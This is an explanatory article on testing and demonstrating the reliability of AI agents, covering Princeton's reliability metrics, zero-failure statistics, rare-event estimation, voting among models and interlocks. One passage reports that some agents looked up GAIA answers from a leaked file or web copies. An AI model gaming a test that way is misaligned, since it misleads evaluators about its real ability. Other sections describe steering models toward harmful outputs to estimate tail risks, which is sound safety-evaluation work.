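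| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

A task with success rate p gets an outcome consistency score of (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online table of results, shows accuracy ranging from 17 to 80 per cent across τ-bench and GAIA, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. These improvements were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. As of November 2026, the tracker had no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

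The separate metrics are more informative than the total:

- Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.
- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the instruction caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can send an agent on an entirely different search.
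- Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. But on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no use for telling which tasks they had got right. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance, so a shop could not rely on most of these agents to flag their own mistakes.
- The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

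The result for failing tools may be too favourable. The researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail, but in their outline of the code, the program retries a failed call up to three times before it reports the fault. At the recovery rates they give, only about 2 per cent of calls would end in an error the agent has to handle.

The overall reliability score is also easy to mistake for a probability of success. An agent that failed every time and correctly predicted each failure would score almost 1. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent answers only 26 per cent of the questions correctly but has a reliability score of 0.82, while GPT-5.5 answers 63 per cent correctly and scores 0.79.

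This also affects the main conclusion, because even a very weak model starts with a high score. The next table shows three models on τ-bench. The figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the matching page for GPT-5.2, and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
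| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

From the first model to the last, accuracy rose by 59 percentage points and reliability by 0.19, but reliability started only 0.30 below its maximum. The gap to the maximum shrank by 74 per cent for accuracy and 63 per cent for reliability, a much smaller difference than the one between the raw gains. The claim that reliability lags well behind accuracy is more convincing for GAIA than for τ-bench.

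The researchers list several limitations of their study. The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one surrounding program, though another might have given different results. The team used a language model to judge safety, and its judgments may be unreliable. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. With 26 tasks in τ-bench, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

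Much of the work was checking the tests. The team's first formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed. Readers of the preprint spotted the mistake, and under the corrected formula a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file that contained them or through copies on the web. Some agents had gone straight to those copies, so part of the accuracy on GAIA had come from looking up the answers. The team closed these routes for the final version.

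### Does reliability come with capability?

Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its developers can study and its owners can avoid, while the other fails on different tasks in every run. A model can also do well on a benchmark's own wording and much worse on a small variation of it. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that capable models will be reliable anyway, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident without ever being wrong. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and that people keep designing harder benchmarks.

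The results for Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash support this reply at pass rates near 30 per cent. The objection is stronger at the rates safety engineers care about, at least for consistency. If an agent's pass rate is 99.9 per cent, its pass^8 is at least 99.2 per cent, however the failures are spread over the tasks, so an engineer who has established that pass rate learns little more from pass^8. The pass rate does not limit the severity of failures in a similar way, because the one run in a thousand that fails could still delete a database.

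## How much testing would show that an agent meets a target?

An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs will usually get through a few hundred test runs without a failure, but so will many agents that fail two or three times as often. Telling them apart takes more runs, and halving the permitted failure rate doubles the number needed.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong account with probability p on each request, independently of the others. Its chance of handling n test requests without a wrong payment is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, this chance drops below 5 per cent at 299 requests. A shop that sees no wrong payments in 299 test requests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent, because an agent with a higher p would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of that result. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which reaches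 0.05 when np is about 3. So n trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

| Limit to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per task | 299 | 473 |
| 10⁻³ per task | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 10⁻⁴ per task | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours (540,000 years) |

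The first three limits are also the upper limits of SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4 for functions that act on demand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends this kind of testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also warns that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Allowing one failure raises the required number of trials by more than half, from 2,995 to 4,742. The shop also has to decide in advance how many failures to allow, because extending the test after a failure gives an unreliable agent a second chance to pass. If the shop plans for 2,995 requests without a failure, sees one and then extends the test to 4,742, an agent whose true failure rate is one in 1,000 has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. The required number of trials grows faster as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026)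 points out for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The zero-failure test can also reject agents that meet the target. An agent that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need a failure rate of about one fifty-eighth of the limit.

A reported failure rate of 0 per cent means little without the number of trials. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines safety results published by AI developers, adds that 0 per cent may not mean zero failures if the developer has not explained how it rounds.

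Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how well a clean result distinguishes between two failure rates. Her example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. A clean result on all 520 favours a failure rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by a factor of only 1.3. At rates this low, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

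### The impossibility arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of arithmetic to software in aircraft and other critical systems. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

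The two NASA researchers then asked whether engineers could extrapolate from debugging records. In one program from an earlier experiment, six corrections had reduced the probability of failure per input from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing, one that handles an input an hour needs 32 years, and one that handles an input a month needs 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls cannot be slowed down, and because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one. The exception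 is much more relevant to agents than to flight controls.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what engineers can conclude about the future from a failure-free test. If an observer considers all failure rates equally plausible before the test, then after t₀ hours without failure, the observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). For this observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another million.

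Littlewood and Strigini admit that such an ignorant observer is unrealistic, so they also worked backwards from a conclusion. In their example, an engineer wants to believe, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must already have put the chance at 46 per cent before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

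Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At that speed, the human rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours, so a target of matching it is about 270 times looser than aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition.

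### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know how the previous version or the same developer's other products performed. Bayesian methods can take such knowledge into account, but a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people know enough to justify all of those probabilities.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the agent fails no more than once in 10,000 tasks". The method then looks for the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Suppose the shop wants to show that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. The worst case puts 90 per cent of the prior probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10 per cent just above one in 1,000, because an agent that barely misses the limit is the unacceptable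 agent most likely to pass the test. After n clean trials, the shop's confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence (0.9), ε is the failure probability it refers to (10⁻⁴) and L is the limit (10⁻³). The table shows how many clean trials would raise the shop's confidence to 95 per cent.

| Initial confidence that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks | Clean trials needed |
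|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | none |

With an initial confidence of 50 per cent, the shop needs slightly more trials than under the zero-failure rule, because the method assumes the worst case for anything the shop has not specified. At 90 per cent, it needs fewer than a third as many.

Prior evidence helps far less with the strictest targets. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure change the odds that the agent meets it by at most about one part in 100,000, so an engineer who wants to be 95 per cent confident after the test must already be about that confident beforehand.

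The harder problem is justifying the initial confidence. Dong and colleagues mention that when some of them previously extended a study of self-driving cars to include prior knowledge, they did not discuss where that knowledge would come from. One possible source is a developer's track record. If all n of its earlier products met the target, and the next one is comparable, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. But the formula assumes that the eight products are known to have met the target, and establishing that for very low failure rates needs the same enormous amount of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini also know of no measure of how similar two programs are, and a new language model may differ from its predecessor in ways its developer does not know.

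### Why agents are easier to test, up to a point

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They deny having set the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that is widely attributed to them. They expected doubts about the test equipment and the oracle to matter more because faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible.

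Developers can test many copies of an agent at once. Suppose a simulated refund takes five minutes and costs 10 cents. A developer who runs 10,000 copies at a time could finish a million refunds in a little over eight hours for $100,000. If none failed, the zero-failure rule would support a failure probability of at most about three in a million.

Butler and Finelli's exception also covers many agents. If an agent does one critical task a day, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per task. Demonstrating this would take 125 million tasks without a failure, which would cost $12.5 million at the same price. By this arithmetic, a large company could afford to test such an agent against aviation's strictest limit. The weak point is the assumption that the simulated tasks are independent, correctly judged samples of the agent's future work.

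### Tests that resemble real use

Xingyu Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often failures will occur. He compares the first kind to driving lessons, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard, and the second to the driving test. Most benchmarks are closer to lessons, because their designers choose difficult tasks. The failure rate on such tasks may be much higher than the rate in ordinary use, or lower if the designers missed something that users do every day.

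Simulated tests can all share the same flaw, and running more of them then makes the estimated failure probability more precise but not more accurate. Suppose one real refund request in 10,000 involves a bank merger that has changed the customer's account number, and the agent always pays the wrong account when this happens. If the simulator never produces this situation, a tester could estimate from a million runs without a failure that the failure probability is below three in a million, when the true figure is at least 33 times as high.

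Testers can include more of the cases they consider risky and correct for it afterwards. If 2 per cent of real requests involve customers who share a name, the shop can devote half its tests to them and then give their failure rate a weight of 2 per cent in the overall estimate. This measures the known danger much more efficiently. But the other 98 per cent of requests, which include the merged bank accounts, still need about 3/p tests of their own without a failure to support a limit of p.

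### Tests that depend on one another

A million runs may also provide much less information than a million independent trials. As with the nine chemical substances, repeated runs of the same task show little about other tasks. If a developer runs each of 1,000 test tasks 1,000 times without a failure, the agent could still fail every time on about three in 1,000 real tasks.

When test conversations share a customer or an incident, a standard correction divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 2,000 conversations in groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the test provides as much evidence as about 690 independent conversations. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.15 to 0.43 per cent. The correction is only rough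 for rare failures, and a test with no failures gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from another source.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* examines published safety results from developers who count their tests differently. OpenAI's result covered repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Using any of these numbers as n in the zero-failure rule would be a mistake.

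### Errors by the oracle

Nobody can read the records of a million runs, so testers rely on automatic checks or another model acting as a judge. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of the successful runs. A million runs would then produce about 100 real failures and 10,000 false alarms. Even if the judge caught every real failure, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

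Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't work well. If the judge's true false-alarm rate is 1.02 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it produces 200 extra false alarms, twice the number of real failures. To measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ this way, the tester would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. People could check all 10,100 flagged runs instead. At a minute each, this would take about 170 hours, which is practical for an occasional test, provided a minute is enough to spot the error.

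False alarms waste effort, but missed failures make an unsafe agent look safe. If a judge misses one failure in five at random, the tester can compensate with a quarter more runs. But no number of runs will reveal a kind of failure that the judge always misses, such as a wrong payment with a convincing explanation. Comparing the shop's ledger before and after each run would catch that payment whatever the agent wrote. The choice of oracle therefore affects how low a failure rate the shop can demonstrate at least as much as the number of runs does.

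### Updates that void the evidence

A test result applies only to the version tested, and Xingyu Zhao counts even a service's filters, caches and routing as parts of that version. He cites Chen and colleagues, who found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently.

Correcting a fault also changes the version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers can be sure the program is no worse than before only after it has run for a long time without a new failure. Retraining a model carries the same risk.

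This makes records of real use less valuable than they look. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day could collect enough error-free refunds to support a limit of 10⁻³ in three days and 10⁻⁴ in a month. A limit of 10⁻⁵ would take 300 days, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then. Simulated tests are easier to repeat for each version. The old version's record may justify some initial confidence in the new one, and in the example above, initial confidence of 90 per cent reduced the number of new tests from 2,995 to 830. Xingyu Zhao suggests light monitoring between full assessments and a new full assessment after any important change.

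### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to contain

Several research groups have tried to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each test request would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. A model may refuse a request nearly every time and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying.

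They found that if p is the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest of n requests, −ln(p) falls by about the same proportion each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 per cent have probabilities of at least one in a million, and the single riskiest has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln(p) falls by a third, from 13.8 for the riskiest of 100 requests to 9.2 for the riskiest of 1,000. Another fall of a third gives 6.1, or a probability of 0.2 per cent, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests. One more gives 4.1, or 1.7 per cent, for the riskiest of 100,000. In practice, the researchers fitted the pattern to the ten riskiest requests in each test.

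To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They measured the probabilities on two Claude models from 2024 and on the base versions of both. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Some forecasts were much less accurate, so the typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests had a typical error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72 per cent of the time.

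The method assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones and that the pattern continues beyond the test. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, to numbers of requests that they could have tested directly, whereas a popular service handles billions. Their shortcut for measuring probabilities also suits chat models better than agents. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities. An agent can make a wrong payment through many different sequences of steps and tool results, so a developer would probably have to run each request many times instead.

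In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure these small probabilities more efficiently. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers in 500 attempts. The paper's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

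In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much lower probabilities by changing the model's weights instead. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. For one type of event with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95 per cent of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. A third approach, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), moves the model's internal activity towards a failure in stages, but its estimates can be biased if it assumes the wrong distribution for that activity.

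The methods of Angell and Yang both need access to the model's internals, so the provider could use them but a shop that rents the model could not. Angell and colleagues also rely on another model to judge which answers are harmful, and they tested only single replies. Long runs would be harder. Yang and colleagues explain that each token contributes a factor to the weight, so small differences multiply and make the estimates very unstable.

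Both methods also estimate the probability of failure for one fixed input, so the shop would still need to know which inputs its customers send. For one abusive request, Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at five in a trillion. When another model reworded the request without changing its meaning, the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000.

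## Can voting, checks and interlocks make up for an unreliable model?

Some targets are too strict for a developer to demonstrate by testing an agent alone. Aircraft engineers have the same problem with their parts, so they design systems in which a catastrophe requires several failures. A developer could try this with an agent by running several copies, having another model check the results, or adding a simple mechanism to block harmful actions.

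### What voting gains and what shared errors take back

Suppose a shop runs three copies of its refund agent on every request and pays the account that at least two of them name. Each copy names the wrong account 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that two or more are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000, which is less than a thirtieth of a single copy's error rate. The probability of paying the wrong account would be lower still, because two wrong copies may name different accounts, and the shop can pass those requests to a person.

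If the copies instead share a tenth of their errors, all three give the same wrong answer to one request in 1,000. Each copy still errs 1 per cent of the time, but the probability of a wrong majority rises to 0.001 + 3 × 0.009², or about 1.2 in 1,000, which is four times the figure for independent errors. Adding copies hardly helps. With five, the probability is still about 1 in 1,000, because all five make the shared errors.

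Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause makes several supposedly separate components fail at once. The counter overflow could have done this to all four of the Boeing 787's generator control units. A stricter voting rule does not prevent it. If the shop paid only when all three copies agreed, independent errors would get through about once in a million requests, but the shared errors would still get through once in 1,000. The shop's staff would also have to handle the nearly 3 per cent of requests on which the copies disagreed.

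Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. If the refund agent picks the wrong customer 60 per cent of the time when two customers share a name, the majority of three copies would be wrong 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 copies would be wrong 98 per cent of the time. Voting can also correct a model that is usually wrong, if its wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time, the right answer will nearly always win a large vote.

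### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

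Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults were subtler than the rest. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They concluded that N-version programming may be less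 reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of these, 27 made no errors in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

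Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. They had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The error appeared in programs written by different agents and in different languages.

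Voting still helped, protecting well against one unusually bad program but poorly against a mistake that several programs shared. A single program failed 387 times per million tests on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. More than half of all the failures came from one bad program, which any two good ones outvote. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three failed 419 times per million tests, presumably because at least two of their members had made the same mistake.

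In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the theoretical gain from voting rem ​ains in practice, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27 per cent if one model had written all three. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made hardly any difference. The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is a problem because safety engineers would want voting to help most in unusual conditions.

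### Different models, similar mistakes

A shop could instead use models from three different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

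Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Part of the reason may be that good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. A developer who replaces three weak voters with three strong ones gets fewer errors but should expect the voters to share a larger proportion of them.

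A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The usual correction for correlation, which has the same form as the one for test conversations that share a customer, gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent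 to only about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on one item in eleven. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes in a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, where its accuracy was much higher.

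The same problem affects a model that checks another model's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own counted as correct. If the refund agent and its checker both mistake one customer for another, the checker will approve the payment. Voting and checking by models can plausibly reduce failures by a small factor, but a claim of a thousandfold reduction would need evidence that their errors are independent, and these studies found that they are not.

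### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result from voting, however, seems to show that it can make up for an unreliable model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small language model, with voting, completed more than a million consecutive steps without a mistake.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Leading models of 2025 could usually write out the solution for five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but almost always failed with more. The researchers used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

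They split the task into single moves and gave each one to a fresh copy of the model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each copy received a description of the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next copy. No copy had to read a long history, so the decline that Sinha and colleagues saw as running sums grew longer could not occur.

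For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Four votes for one move and one for another would settle it, for example. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a voting margin of three reduces the chance of error on each move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any wrong move in the whole puzzle to about one in 1,000. With a margin of two, the chance of any wrong move in the puzzle would be 65 per cent. Without voting, the model would make about a thousand wrong moves.

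The program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long answers were a sign that the model had become confused, and about one in ten was wrong. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, so it mainly removed shared errors. Some shared errors remained, since one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

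The method needed at least three answers for every move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of one in 1,000, raising the margin by one vote would in theory allow a task a thousand times longer. Giving each copy more moves at a time costs much more, because votes count only if whole sequences match exactly. By the paper's formula, with the same margin of three, the cost would be 2.7 times as high with 1,000 moves per copy and about 22,000 times as high with 10,000. The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models they considered, and they estimate this choice saved thousands of dollars.

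The result is real, but the task suited the method unusually well. The researchers put a known strategy in every prompt, so the model never had to decide how to break the problem down. A few numbers described the whole state of the puzzle. Each position had exactly one right move under that strategy, so the program could compare votes character by character. No move took effect until the vote was over. The method also requires the right answer to be the model's most likely one at every step, because extra votes can't correct a step where a wrong answer is more likely.

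The evidence for independent errors was fairly weak. The researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. But at an error rate near one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so even if the runs shared a tenth of their errors on average, there would be a good chance of seeing no overlap. The completed puzzle is better evidence, though only for this puzzle.

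Most work that people give to agents lacks some of these features. When an agent repairs a program or plans a journey, many next steps are acceptable, and two good answers rarely match word for word. A second model could judge whether they mean the same thing, but it would also make errors. How to divide the work into steps is usually unknown at the start, and the researchers say it is an open question how to find the division automatically. They had promising early results with models that split up long multiplications, which also have exact answers.

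Voting may still work for parts of an open-ended task. Three copies of the refund agent will word their emails to a customer differently, but the shop can check that the refund amounts and account numbers match exactly. This would catch occasional slips, such as two swapped digits, but not a wrong customer record that every copy accepts.

### Interlocks

An interlock is a simple separate mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the agent decides. A microwave oven's interlock cuts the power when the door opens, whatever program is running. For the refund agent, an interlock could be a few lines of ordinary code that reject any payment to an account other than the one that paid for the order.

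Such a program has the advantage of being simpler than a second model, so engineers can apply all the standards' usual methods to it, including those that do not work on a model's weights, such as tracing each line to a requirement. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses this kind of pairing, in which one channel is complex and presumably contains faults, while the other is simple enough that it may contain none.

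Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two imperfect channels, because the same difficult cases may defeat both. But a fault-free channel handles difficult cases as well as easy ones. Xingyu Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that engineers can therefore multiply the complex channel's failure probability by the probability that the simple channel has any faults. If an agent issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 tasks, and engineers are 99.9 per cent confident that the interlock is fault-free, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most one in a million per task. That confidence has to be justified, and engineers who have misunderstood the hazard are likely to be too confident about both channels.

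An interlock also needs the right information. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The command is safe when the light beam that guards the machine is clear and dangerous when somebody's arm is blocking it. A filter that receives only the text must give the same answer in both cases, however capable its model is, so it is wrong in one of them.

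They tested four small open models on 15 such pairs. Given only the text, one model allowed every command and another refused every one, so neither got both halves of any pair right. When the prompt also contained the safety rules and the current sensor readings, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15, but only because the same rules had defined the correct answers. The test was small and no commands ran on a real machine, but the argument about missing information does not depend on the size of the test. An interlock for a machine needs correctly written rules and current readings from sensors that the agent cannot alter.

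Rules can also constrain agents whose actions are purely digital. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one rule-based system, AgentSpec, prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in more than 90 per cent of cases. This is useful, but a barrier that misses up to one dangerous action in ten can reduce a failure rate only about tenfold. Another system, Agent-C, kept agents entirely within its rules on retail and airline benchmarks, but that result covers only the rules its developers had encoded.

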